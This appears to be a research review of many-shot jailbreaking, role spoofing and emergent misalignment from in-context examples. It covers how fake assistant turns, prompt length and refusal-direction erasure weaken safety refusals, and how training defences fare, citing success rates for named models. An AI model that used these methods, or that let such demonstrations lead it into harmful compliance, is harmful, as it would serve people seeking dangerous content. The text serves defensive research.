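A language model receives a whole conversation as one stream of tokens. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes how software builds this stream using a chat template, a set of formatting rules that marks where each message begins and ends and gives it a role. The system role is for the developer's standing instructions, the user role for requests, and the assistant role for the model's answers. Models that operate software also receive its results in a tool role.

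Training gives these roles different standing. In post-training, the model learns to predict only the assistant's messages and treats the others as input to respond to. Developers also train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which system instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank anything in a tool result. Earlier assistant messages instead set the persona that the model adopts later, according to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026). Demonstrations written as assistant messages therefore appear where the model's own earlier replies would normally be.

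The role markers are enough to identify each speaker, but models also rely on less dependable cues. Edelman and colleagues found that models inferred the speaker partly from the style and meaning of a message and partly from the structure around it, and that the balance differed between models. In the experiments in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, models identified the speaker by style rather than role markers when the two conflicted. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) found that fine-tuned models often relied on the type of task, or closeness to the start of the text, instead of the role itself.

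Further training can change which cue a model uses to tell who is speaking. Edelman and colleagues trained a small network on artificial conversations, and it learned to identify speakers mainly by content. After they trained it to ignore misleading content, it relied on structure instead. So two developers could both teach their models about roles and still get models that treat the same demonstrations differently.

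Open models give roles very different weight. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open models conflicting instructions, such as two formats for the same output, and recorded which instruction each model followed. When an instruction at the start of the system message conflicted with a later one, every Qwen model usually followed the later one. Qwen3-14B followed the earlier one in only 6% of the replies that obeyed either instruction, or 17% with step-by-step reasoning turned on. OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models followed the instruction in the equivalent position in most of the conflicts where it came first and the model took an action.

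Splitting text into separate messages also changed its effect. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, models followed the first 72% to 95% of the time. When they were in separate messages, that rate fell by 20 to 61 percentage points. These tests used ordinary instructions and didn't measure refusal, but they suggest that the same demonstrations could have different effects as separate turns than as a single block of text.

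### Behaviour to continue or evidence to consult

The most careful experiments on this point measure emergent misalignment, the spread of one narrow kind of bad behaviour to unrelated questions, rather than the return of a refused behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes how researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and found that it also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

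*Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (Afonin et al., 2026) found that examples in a prompt can cause a similar spread without changing the model's weights. It attributed the spread to a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that telling the model to prioritise the context increased the spread. As *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* points out, however, prompts in earlier work presented the harmful answers as an assistant's replies and left the next reply open. Results from those prompts could not show whether the model was reacting to the harmful text or to the invitation to continue it.

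To separate the two, *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* presented the same eight harmful answers either as demonstrations or as excerpts from documents. The answers gave reckless advice about money or extreme sports. The researchers then asked 64 other questions, counted the answers that were coherent but misaligned, and repeated the test with ten different sets of examples. Google's closed model Gemini 3.1 Pro gave such answers to 30.6% of the questions when the financial advice appeared as demonstrations and 0.6% when it appeared in documents. For sports advice, the rates were 32.3% and 0.8%. The gap was almost as large on 35 questions unrelated to money, physical risk, health or crime.

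Documents also led to harmful answers when the prompt asked the model to continue in the same manner. In a test with one set of financial examples, this request raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to 68.0%. The request had no effect when the documents contained safe advice of similar length. The effect therefore required both harmful content and a reason to continue it.

Another experiment presented the harmful answers either as earlier assistant messages or as tool results, with or without a request to continue the pattern. The table shows the share of misaligned answers for Gemini and xAI's Grok 4.1.

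| Model and topic | Assistant, no request | Assistant, request | Tool, no request | Tool, request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, finance | 4.8% | 52.4% | 0.0% | 44.8% |
| Gemini, sports | 1.0% | 45.7% | 1.0% | 45.7% |
| Grok, finance | 0.0% | 35.2% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Grok, sports | 0.0% | 19.0% | 0.0% | 1.9% |

Gemini continued the pattern regardless of the role, while Grok did so almost only when the answers appeared to be its own. This is the best evidence that models can treat identical text differently. However, the difference between the two roles in Grok was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

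A system message could also change how Gemini treated the text. When the system message described the harmful material as untrusted evidence, the share of misaligned responses fell from 40–56% to zero with the same user message.

Most of the other models were not susceptible. Kimi K2.5 showed a small effect with examples of false beliefs (6.2%, against 0% for documents) and almost none with financial advice. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers, though the test had only 32 answers per condition and could easily have missed a rate of a few per cent. Seven other open models from the Qwen and Mistral families showed no consistent difference between demonstrations and documents.

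### Broad misbehaviour is a different outcome

Both Afonin and colleagues' study and *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* measure misbehaviour on new, mostly harmless questions. In-context re-learning is narrower, because the model answers a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. A model can be prone to only one of them. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Mistral-7B v0.2 gave misaligned answers at most 1% of the time after eight harmful examples, but it answered most HarmBench requests when given Wei and colleagues' demonstrations.

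Adding examples may also make misaligned answers less common while making compliance with harmful requests more common. About 40% of Gemini's answers were misaligned with two to eight financial examples, but only 8% were with 64, as refusals became more common. This result comes from a single set of examples, so their content could be responsible, but it differs from the steady rise in compliance that Anil and colleagues found for harmful requests.

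In one test in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, the model received a mixture of harmful and safe documents and then a question about the same subject. When the prompt presented the documents as evidence, 1.0% of the financial answers and 2.6% of the sports answers were unsafe. When it presented them as behaviour to follow, the rates were 18.8% and 54.5%. The way the prompt presents the documents therefore also affects behaviour close to the examples, although a model would not normally refuse these questions.

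Presentation also matters in fine-tuning. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) converted advice into computer code, and code into advice, while keeping the content the same. This reduced the resulting misalignment by 52.5% on average. Misalignment after fine-tuning was strongest on questions that the base model represented as similar to the training data. This pattern did not appear when a prompt told a model to adopt a harmful persona, so fine-tuning and prompting may spread bad behaviour in different ways.

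### Changing the format of the dialogue

Anil and colleagues tested how format affects re-learning by showing Claude 2.0 demonstrations of insulting answers in several dialogue formats that differed from the one used in its training. The changes shifted the intercept of the power law but left its slope almost unchanged.

Unfamiliar formats seemed to make the demonstrations more effective on Claude 2.0. These formats should have slowed learning if the model had learned from the demonstrations only because they looked like its own messages. Anil and colleagues suggest that the new formats may have helped because the prompts no longer resembled the data used in safety tuning. In this experiment, how the model treated the examples had much the same effect as a change in starting probability, which would not explain why two models have different slopes.

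The experiment covered only one closed model and one behaviour. It also compared different kinds of dialogue, whereas the large difference in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* was between dialogue and quotation. Its result is still a reason to be cautious about removing role markers from prompts, one of the defences that Ackerman and Panickssery tested.

### Length as a separate cause

Adding examples also makes a prompt longer, and length alone might weaken refusals. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tried to separate the effect of length from that of the examples in open models, using prompts of up to about 128,000 tokens. They chose 50 harmful requests that models refused without examples, and repeated each test with the examples in five random orders.

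With an ordinary instruction to be helpful and up to 256 harmful examples, no model answered more than 10% of the requests. With 512 examples, which nearly filled the available space, the rates varied enormously:

- **Qwen2.5:** 92% for the 7B model, 22% for the 14B and 4% for the 72B
- **Llama 3.1:** 0% for the 8B model and 78% for the 70B
- **Llama 3.2:** 0% for the 3B model

Going from 256 to 512 examples doubles the evidence as well as the length, so these jumps alone do not show that length is the cause. Kim and colleagues therefore varied the length of each example. In these and most of their later tests, the prompt began with an instruction urging the model to comply. With 128 examples, Qwen2.5-7B answered 92% of the requests when each example had about 1,000 tokens, 4% when each had about 250, and 2% when each had about 64. For this model, total length mattered more than the number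 of examples. But Llama-3.1-70B answered 68% of the requests after 128 of the shortest examples, so this does not hold for every model.

Longer examples might also teach the model more. The stronger test used prompts filled with text without harmful answers. The table shows success rates at about 128,000 tokens, with the rates for an unfilled prompt in the first row.

| Text before the request | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
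|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 2% | 3% |
| Harmful questions and answers | 87% | 0% | 85% |
| Harmless questions and answers | 71% | 2% | 33% |
| Ordinary essays | 68% | 0% | 15% |
| Meaningless questions and answers | 10% | 4% | 76% |
| Meaningless prose | 18% | 5% | 95% |

These results are hard to explain by learning from examples alone. Essays raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 10% to 68%, although they contain no answers to imitate. Harmless questions and answers, by contrast, might teach a model to answer whatever comes next, as Kim and colleagues suggest. In the mixture theorem, text that is equally likely under the harmful and safe parts leaves the odds unchanged. The power law depends on the number of demonstrations, and the essay prompts contained none.

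Kim and colleagues conclude that length is the main factor and that content matters little, but their figures support only the claim about length, and only for some models. Meaningless questions and answers left Qwen2.5-7B at its starting rate of compliance, while Llama-3.1-70B was far more compliant after meaningless prose than after essays of the same length. Length seems to weaken refusals in both models, but the effect depends on the content. Kim and colleagues also found little difference between harmful topics, whereas Anil and colleagues found that varied examples worked better than narrow ones. The two teams obtained their examples in different ways, which may explain the disagreement.

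Several features of the experiment could exaggerate the effect of length. The instruction to comply was present in every test in the table, so a long text may have helped that instruction succeed instead of weakening refusals directly. The Qwen models used YaRN, a method that lets a model read longer texts, and may have worked poorly near the limit. The automatic judge focused on whether the model had agreed to the request, so it may have counted some confused answers as successes.

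Llama-3.1-8B's success rate stayed near zero for most numbers of harmful examples. The examples made harmful answers steadily more likely, as shown by their falling negative log-likelihood, but not by enough to overcome the refusal. At moderate lengths, with the instruction to comply, essays raised the success rate to 44%, while the main set of harmful examples never raised it above 10%.

In the base model, by contrast, harmful examples increased compliance and harmless ones had little effect. Instruction tuning may therefore have taught Llama-3.1-8B to treat a series of harmful answers as a warning. Kim and colleagues note that Meta reported fine-tuning Llama 3.1 against prompts with many harmful examples, which could have had this effect.

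### Could this explain the gaps between models?

Training for long prompts could plausibly explain the gap between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in Kim and colleagues' tests. However, Chen and colleagues found Llama-3.1-8B more vulnerable than Qwen2.5-7B. Kim and colleagues excluded requests that models answered at the outset, which would lower their rates, but this alone probably does not explain Llama-3.1-8B's rate of 0%. The choice and presentation of the examples may account for much of the remaining difference between the two studies. If so, neither model is better in general at resisting examples.

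The results within each family are also hard to attribute to a developer's general approach. At the longest prompts, larger Qwen2.5 models complied less than smaller ones, while larger Llama 3.1 models complied more. If each developer used similar long-context training for its whole family, something else must explain why its small and large models differ.

Role training could help explain why GPT-OSS-20B resisted demonstrations in Dai and Patel's tests. Laddha and colleagues note that OpenAI trained the GPT-OSS models to rank system instructions above developer instructions, and both above the user's. A model trained this way might be less likely to follow a pattern in the prompt. But ranking instructions differs from discounting invented assistant messages, and OpenAI's safety data could have produced the same resistance.

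However, how well a model follows the instruction hierarchy may reveal little about how it treats demonstrations. In every model that Laddha and colleagues tested, including GPT-OSS, instructions for choosing a tool or writing a file prevailed less often when they were in the system or developer message than when identical text was in a labelled user message. Qwen3.5 models gave the system message little weight, yet Qwen3.5 showed no emergent misalignment in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*.

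The missing experiment would compare several open models of the same size, using the same harmful requests and compliant answers. One condition would present the answers as the assistant's earlier messages, a second would present them as quoted documents, and a third would replace them with harmless text of equal length. Measuring success rates and negative log-likelihood at several prompt lengths would yield a prior and a slope for each model in each condition. If the gaps between models nearly disappeared when the answers were quoted, that would be strong evidence for the fourth explanation. If the gaps remained when harmless text replaced the answers, differences in how the models handle long prompts would be a more likely explanation.

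Existing studies each cover part of this. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* kept the answers constant but measured broad misbehaviour, and its clearest effects were in closed models. Kim and colleagues varied length and content in open models, but not the role of the examples. *Role Embeddings* (2025) adds a signal to every token to identify its author's role, and tests the method on prompts with many harmful demonstrations. This test can show whether clearer authorship protects a particular model, but not whether differences in how models recognise authorship explain the gaps between released models.

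## Where they part: can training slow the re-learning or only delay it?

If safety tuning can only lower the prior, every model that learns from examples will eventually comply, and a better-tuned model will only need a longer prompt. If it can also flatten the slope, one model could keep refusing at prompt lengths where another of the same size fully complies.

In the power law, NLL = C·n^(−α) + K, lowering the prior means raising C, while slowing the re-learning means lowering α. Suppose α is 0.5, K is zero and a model complies after 50 demonstrations. Doubling C raises the number needed from 50 to 200, while halving α raises it from 50 to 2,500. Either change only delays compliance. To protect a model at every prompt length, training would have to reduce α to zero or raise the floor K above the level at which the model complies.

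### Training Claude against demonstrations

Anil and colleagues tested whether training aimed at the attack itself could slow the re-learning. They built prompts with 1 to 10 demonstrations, in which the example requests, the example answers and the final request could each be harmless or harmful. They trained the model to give a harmless final answer in all eight combinations. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continued for about a billion tokens, and the tests used up to 30 demonstrations.

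The training made harmful answers less likely initially but left the exponent almost unchanged, so each additional harmful demonstration still had its usual effect. But demonstrations of harmless answers stopped making a difference, because the model had already learned to give such answers without them.

Reinforcement learning gave the same result. Anil and colleagues started from a smaller Claude 2.0 model and replaced the usual safety prompts with prompts containing up to 10 demonstrations, and a preference model penalised harmful answers. C rose, but α did not fall and K did not shift significantly. Including demonstrations in up to half of all training prompts made no qualitative difference.

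During reinforcement learning, the harmless test answers also became less likely, probably because the model's style had drifted away from the style of those answers. The same drift could explain part of the rise in C for harmful answers. If it does, the training protected the model less than it appears to from the curves.

Anil and colleagues concluded that none of this training gave lasting protection. They did not rule out that a qualitatively different kind of training might work, but expected one without side effects to be hard to find. If re-learning relies on the same internal mechanisms as ordinary in-context learning, weakening the first could damage the second.

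### Training Llama against demonstrations

Ackerman and Panickssery got a more hopeful result with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In their training prompts, a supposed assistant either answered 8 to 49 harmful questions or insulted the user 8 to 65 times. Each prompt ended with a refusal in the first case and a polite answer in the second. Training made only this last reply more likely, so the model was never trained to produce the harmful answers or insults.

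Half of these prompts used Llama's real role markers, and the other half put the invented conversation inside a single user message with made-up speaker labels. Ackerman and Panickssery added ordinary conversations and number-sequence tasks to preserve the model's other abilities, for a total of about 4,000 examples.

They then measured the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of bad answers after 0 to 48 demonstrations, using 100 test requests from each of four datasets. The model had trained on other examples from two of the datasets and on none from the other two. Before training, bad answers became steadily more likely as demonstrations were added. After training, each added demonstration raised that likelihood much less on all four datasets, and often not at all.

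Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 also judged the model's replies to the longest prompts, which had 28 demonstrations for the third harmful set and 48 for the others. The table shows the share of replies rated appropriate, averaged over the two judges.

| Test set | Original model | Role markers removed | Trained model | Trained, markers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set used in training | 55% | 99% | 98% | 97.5% |
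| Harmful questions, second set | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful questions, third set | 78.5% | 100% | 96% | 99.5% |
| Insults | 3.5% | 36.5% | 98.5% | 98.5% |

On the first set, training improved the result by 42 points with Claude as the judge (95% interval 32–52) and by 44 with GPT-4 (34–54). The improvements on the other three sets were also statistically significant. The results on the two new sets show that the model had not just memorised its training questions, although those sets test the same general kind of behaviour.

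These judgements alone cannot show that training slowed the re-learning, because a model with a much lower prior and an unchanged slope could also refuse nearly everything after 48 demonstrations. The evidence for slowing is the flatter NLL curves.

### Removing the role markers

A company that hosts a model can strip role markers from user messages. An invented conversation then reaches the model as part of one user message, and the attacker has to label the speakers some other way. For the original Llama model, stripping the markers flattened the slope on all four datasets and eliminated nearly all the bad replies to harmful questions.

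Stripping the markers worked less well against insults. Only 27% of the replies were appropriate according to Claude, and 46% according to GPT-4. The final question in this test was harmless and contained nothing to trigger a refusal, which may be why the examples still had so much influence.

The flatter slope conflicts with Anil and colleagues' finding that changing the dialogue format left Claude 2.0's slope almost unchanged. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that the slope flattened partly because Llama-3.1-8B was too weak to work out from unfamiliar labels who was speaking. Claude 2.0 could work this out, and when Anil and colleagues used unrelated words as speaker labels, its internal activity at those words came to resemble its activity at the real markers within a few exchanges. Removing markers may therefore protect larger models less.

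Someone running an open model can also put the markers back. Training has the advantage of changing the weights, although anyone with a copy can fine-tune the changes away. Chen and colleagues instead add one safety example to the prompt, and they count training's need for access to the weights as a drawback. The developer of an open model has that access but cannot control what other people put in their prompts.

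Ackerman and Panickssery also tried adding a signal to the model's internal activity to mark whether text came from the user or the assistant. The signal was either too weak to help or strong enough to disrupt ordinary processing, and training the model with it did not work reliably better than fine-tuning alone. They also trained the model to predict the fake assistant's messages as well as the final good reply. This flattened the slope very well, but they abandoned the method because it might have taught the model to behave badly.

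### What the training cost

A model that learns to disregard bad examples might also become worse at learning from useful ones. To check this, Ackerman and Panickssery gave the trained and original models up to 64 examples, each a string of ones and zeros followed by a matching string of the words "odd" and "even". The prompt did not explain the task, so the models had to infer it from the examples. The two models did equally well.

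This evidence is encouraging but narrow, because the training data included number-sequence tasks to protect this sort of ability. The training may do more damage to performance on harmless tasks that resemble the attack. For example, the trained model might be more likely to refuse a novelist who supplies samples of a rude character's dialogue and asks for more.

The model did not become generally overcautious. Ackerman and Panickssery tested it on 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones that looked harmful. It refused significantly fewer of the harmless requests than the original model and at least as many of the harmful ones. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversation, it scored 7.73 out of 10 against the original's 7.85, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

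In long, ordinary conversations, the trained model explained less and used fewer lists than the original. When GPT-4 compared the two models' replies side by side in a varied set of real conversations, it preferred the original's 53% of the time and the trained model's 18%. When the judges saw each reply on its own, they found no significant difference in how appropriate the two models' replies were. Ackerman and Panickssery expect more varied conversations in the training data to reduce the problem.

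### Do the two results conflict?

The two teams reached opposite conclusions about the slope, but their experiments differed in several ways.

| | Anil and colleagues | Ackerman and Panickssery |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Anthropic's Claude models | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Demonstrations in training | 1–10 | 8–65 |
| Demonstrations in tests | Up to 30 | Up to 48 |
| Amount of SFT | About a billion tokens | About 4,000 examples |
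| Judged replies after training | Not reported | Nearly all appropriate |

Anil and colleagues tested Claude on up to three times as many demonstrations as they had used in training, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery stayed within their training range. Llama could therefore have learned to resist only series of roughly the lengths it had seen. But this cannot be the whole explanation. If the training had worked on Claude up to ten demonstrations and failed beyond that, the curve would have been flat at first and then steep, whereas Anil and colleagues describe an exponent that barely changed.

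The amount of training does not explain the difference either. Ackerman and Panickssery trained Llama on 4,000 examples of up to 8,192 tokens each. That is at most about 33 million tokens, roughly a thirtieth of what Anil and colleagues used.

Ackerman and Panickssery credit the made-up speaker labels, and report that without them the trained model does not generalise beyond its training set. This is plausible, because varied labels make it harder for a model to rely on one familiar format and may push it to react to the pattern of bad answers. If they are right, a fairly small choice about training data can determine whether a model's slope changes, and developers who choose differently could produce models that differ greatly in how well they resist demonstrations.

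The 4,000 examples may also have strengthened a resistance to unsafe demonstrations that Llama 3.1 had already partly learned. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reports that fine-tuning its models to answer safely after such demonstrations neutralised even prompts with 256 of them. Yet before training on the 4,000 examples, nearly half of Llama-3.1-8B's replies on one harmful set were inappropriate after only 48 demonstrations. Meta's fine-tuning evidently did not work for every prompt or model size, and the same could be true of Ackerman and Panickssery's.

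### A projected failure at about 256 demonstrations

The slope remained on some datasets after training. On the harmful set used in training, Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that the model starts to give bad answers when the NLL of those answers falls to about 1.0. They extended the trained model's line and projected that the NLL would reach this level at about 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens. By this estimate, training delays compliance on this dataset.

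They describe 32,000 tokens as about four times the model's context window. But Kim and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on prompts of about 128,000 tokens, so the projected failure is well within the model's range and easy to test.

The projection is also shaky. It extends the line to more than five times the largest number of demonstrations tested. The threshold of 1.0 comes partly from the original model's replies after four demonstrations. About 94% of those replies were appropriate, but the share was almost the same with no demonstrations, so the demonstrations probably did not cause the few bad replies. The real threshold may be a lower NLL, which the trained model would reach later, or never reach if its curve levels off first.

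A test of the projection should record the model's replies as well as the NLL, because Kim and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B can keep assigning higher probability to harmful answers while almost never complying.

### Training on longer conversations and prompts

Later researchers have trained open models to refuse during long conversations. In *MTSA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained an attacking model and a target model against each other for three rounds, using dialogues of up to five exchanges. They scored each of the target's replies by how the rest of the dialogue turned out, so a harmless-looking reply that later led to harm received a low score.

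After the training, the attacking model's success rate fell from 74.5% to 23.5% against Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, and from 50.5% to 24.0% against Llama-2-7B-chat. Two attacks that were not part of the training also succeeded less often against Zephyr, falling from 43.5% to 12.5% and from 57.5% to 19.5%. The effect on harmless requests is unclear, because Guo and colleagues report both a 5.62% increase in wrongful refusals and lower scores on a test of wrongful refusals.

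Yan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *MUSE*, used direct preference optimisation (DPO) on whole conversations and on risky moments within them. They found these moments by searching many possible conversations with Llama-3-8B, then trained that model and two others on the resulting data. The table shows their own attack's success rates on HarmBench.

| Model | Before | Ordinary DPO | DPO with risky moments |
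|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 36.0% | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 44.5% | 7.0% | 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.5% | 54.5% | 47.5% |

Yan and colleagues' training left two models of similar size 46 points apart, while Guo and colleagues' method brought two models that had started 24 points apart to almost the same rate. This may be because Guo and colleagues produced each model's training data by attacking that model, whereas Yan and colleagues took all their data from attacks on Llama-3-8B. Training against one model's weaknesses may do less for a model with different weaknesses. The gap also depends on the attack, since Qwen improved much more against another one, from 57.0% to 14.5%.

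Neither study measured the effect of adding more demonstrations to a prompt. In their conversations, the attacker adapts to the model's real replies, and more exchanges do not necessarily make the attack stronger. Guo and colleagues' attacking model drew the most harmful replies in the third exchange and did worse in longer conversations. The results show that training on conversations can make open models much harder to persuade, but they provide little evidence about whether it slows re-learning as demonstrations are added.

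*LongSafety* (2024) addresses prompt length more directly. It fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on safety examples with long prompts, which made both models safer on long and short prompts. The long examples generally worked better than two common safety datasets and a short version of the same data. Safety training on short prompts may therefore leave a weakness on longer ones, but we can't tell from an overall safety score whether training lowered a model's prior or flattened its slope.

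### What would decide the point

The most direct test would be to give Ackerman and Panickssery's trained model 48, 128, 256 and 512 demonstrations. If its NLL curve stayed flat far beyond the lengths used in training, training would have done more than delay the re-learning. If the curve turned downwards soon after 65 demonstrations, the model would have learned to resist only at the lengths it was trained on. If the curve started higher but fell steadily at the same rate as before training, that would support Anil and colleagues' conclusion that training only delays the re-learning.

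The test would need a comparison with harmless text of equal length, because long prompts alone can weaken refusals. It should also include a kind of bad behaviour absent from the training data. To find out why the two teams disagreed, researchers could train several copies of one model, varying the maximum number of demonstrations and including the made-up speaker labels for only some copies.

Repeating the training on several open models of the same size would help show whether training explains the differences between released models. In Dai and Patel's tests, GPT-OSS-20B already had a nearly flat compliance curve up to 128 demonstrations. If the same training data also flattened the curves of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, safety tuning would be enough to explain such resistance. If it worked on some of them but only delayed compliance in others, the base model would have to be part of the explanation.

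## Where they part: what changes inside the model as examples accumulate?

Examples in the prompt make compliance more likely, but researchers disagree about what they change inside the model. The examples may reactivate a behaviour that safety tuning suppressed but did not remove, while the model still represents the request as harmful. Or they may stop the model from representing the request as harmful, so that it processes the request like an ordinary one. Some researchers compare each example to a small step of fine-tuning, which could itself have either effect.

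If the examples weaken a model's recognition of harmful requests, open models with a stronger internal signal of harm should keep refusing through more examples. If recognition stays intact, the differences between models depend on how strongly each one connects it to refusal.

### The refusal direction

For each token it processes, a language model computes a long list of numbers called activations, which each layer updates. A direction is a pattern across that list, and a token's activity along the direction measures how strongly the pattern is present. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights and found that one direction in each model largely controls whether it refuses.

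To find it, they ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted one average from the other:

r = mean activations (harmful) − mean activations (harmless)

They did this at every layer, for each token that the chat template adds after the instruction, and kept the candidate direction that worked best on further instructions. Erasing this direction from a model's activations made it answer harmful requests that it had refused. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma-7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

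The models kept nearly all their other abilities without the direction. In the largest model of each family, the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by at most 1.4 points. Erasing a direction adds no knowledge to a model, so the model must already have been able to produce the harmful answers. This is strong evidence that safety tuning suppresses behaviour, but it does not show that examples in the prompt work by weakening the same direction.

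The closest evidence in the paper comes from a different attack on a small model, Qwen-1.8B. Arditi and colleagues added a string, found by automated search, to 128 harmful instructions. Activity along the refusal direction fell to about the level for harmless instructions, while a random string of the same length had little effect. The network components that contributed most to the direction shifted their attention from the instruction to the added string. A long series of examples might shift their attention in the same way, but results from one string and one model can't establish that.

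The direction also does not account for every refusal. With the direction removed, Llama-2-7B-chat answered 79.9% of HarmBench requests without Meta's safety message, but only 22.6% when the message was included. For Qwen-7B-chat, the rates were 74.8% without its developer's message and 79.2% with it. Further analysis suggested that the wording of the messages did not fully explain the difference, and that the models may respond differently to system messages in general. Wei and colleagues kept Meta's message in place when they tested demonstrations, so some of Llama-2's early resistance may have come from a mechanism outside this direction.

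Later studies found more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals of tasks the model can't do. The directions differed, but steering along them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones. Wollschläger and colleagues, as described in *Minionese* (2026), found families of directions that can control refusal.

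*Minionese* also describes an experiment in which Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness, measured at the instruction, from a direction for refusal, measured just after it. They found that at least some jailbreaks can suppress refusal and get a model to comply while it still represents the request as harmful.

### How a request drifts

Chen and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the same harmful request after 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful demonstrations, and recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt. They reduced these activations to two dimensions, chosen to capture the main variation among harmful and harmless prompts presented on their own.

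After one demonstration, the request lay among the harmful prompts. It moved towards the harmless ones each time the number of demonstrations doubled, and by 16 it was clearly on the harmless side. This happened in both models. Chen and colleagues interpret it as a breakdown in the association between the request and harm.

However, the plot cannot separate recognition of harm from refusal, because the models normally refuse the harmful prompts used to define its two dimensions and answer the harmless ones. Movement between the two groups could therefore reflect a weaker signal of harm, a weaker tendency to refuse, or both. Chen and colleagues also took their measurements at the end of the prompt, close to where Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal.

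A two-dimensional plot also leaves out most of the information in the activations. Two prompts that lie close together on the plot can be far apart in the full space, so the drift does not show that the model represents the request as it would a harmless one. Some of the movement may also come from the prompt getting longer. A control with harmless text of equal length would have tested this. Kim and colleagues had already found that filling a long prompt with harmless questions and answers, or with meaningless text, can weaken refusals.

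Crossing to the harmless side also doesn't guarantee compliance. Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 had both crossed after 16 demonstrations, but Llama-3.1 answered far more of the harmful requests in Chen and colleagues' attack tests.

### Do examples act like fine-tuning?

Chen and colleagues argue that demonstrations cause the drift by acting as implicit fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the weights in small steps, called gradient steps, each calculated to make an example answer more likely.

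Part of the argument concerns a single layer. Suppose that adding a token to the prompt changes the layer's input from A to A + ΔA, and that W is the layer's matrix of weights. Changing the weights instead of adding the token can give the same output:

W(A + ΔA) = (W + W·ΔA·Aᵀ / ‖A‖²)·A

This simplified version of their equation is exact, but it holds for any added text, including an essay, so it does not show that harmful demonstrations change the effective weights in the way that training on them would. The equivalent change also depends on A, and therefore on the final request, whereas fine-tuning produces the same set of weights for all requests.

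The rest of the argument concerns activations. Let Z(x) be the activations for request x, L_i the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the answer in demonstration *i*, and η the size of the step. Chen and colleagues set the activations after N demonstrations equal to those the model would have after a gradient step on the same examples. They then approximate the shift as

ΔZ(x) ≈ −(η/N) · Σ ∇Z(x)·∇L_i

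Here ∇L_i is the gradient for one demonstration, and ∇Z(x) converts a change in the weights into a change in the activations. This first-order approximation treats the effect of the step as linear. It is reliable for small steps, but the drift it is supposed to explain is large enough to move a request from one group of prompts to the other.

A more serious problem is that the derivation assumes the equivalence it is meant to prove. It starts by equating the effect of demonstrations in the prompt with that of a gradient step, then works out where such a step would lead. The researchers could have tested the equivalence by fine-tuning a copy of each model on the same examples and comparing its full activations with those of the original model given the examples in its prompt, but they reported no such comparison.

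The formula also averages the gradients by dividing their sum by N. With a fixed step size, 16 similar demonstrations would move the request about as far as one, so the formula does not explain why the drift grows as demonstrations are added. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation does not fully capture the details of a model's architecture or alignment. Those details would have to explain the gap between Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5.

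Implicit fine-tuning can be tested even as an analogy. If the effects of demonstrations simply add up, their order should not matter, but it did in Dai and Patel's tests. Harmful examples had a much larger effect just before the final request than at the start or in the middle of the series, where their effects were nearly the same. Real fine-tuning can also depend on order, because each step starts from weights that earlier steps have changed. The result therefore rules out a simple sum, but the process could still resemble fine-tuning in some ways.

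If each example moved the model by an equal step, adding examples should also keep making harmful answers more likely. *In-Context Learning, Can It Break Safety?* (Xhonneux et al., 2024) found that examples raised the probability of harmful answers in Llama models only up to a plateau, and that the models stayed safe even with very many examples. Ordinary fine-tuning also slows down once a model has learned its examples, so the plateau is again evidence specifically against equal steps.

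Harmless demonstrations fit the analogy with training less well. A model already tends to answer harmless requests, so training on such answers should have little effect on its refusals. Yet in Dai and Patel's fitted curves, adding 32 harmless demonstrations to a fixed number of harmful ones roughly halved the odds of compliance in Gemma-4-31B and Llama-3.1-8B. It had no detectable effect on OLMo-3.1-32B.

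Dai and Patel also tested OLMo at earlier stages of its training. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), 32 harmless demonstrations raised the odds that it would comply with a harmful request by about 38%. The effect disappeared after direct preference optimisation (DPO) and did not return after reinforcement learning. Because the base model was the same throughout, this is unusually direct evidence that the tuning method can change how examples affect a model. However, the evidence comes from only one model, and Dai and Patel do not establish the internal cause.

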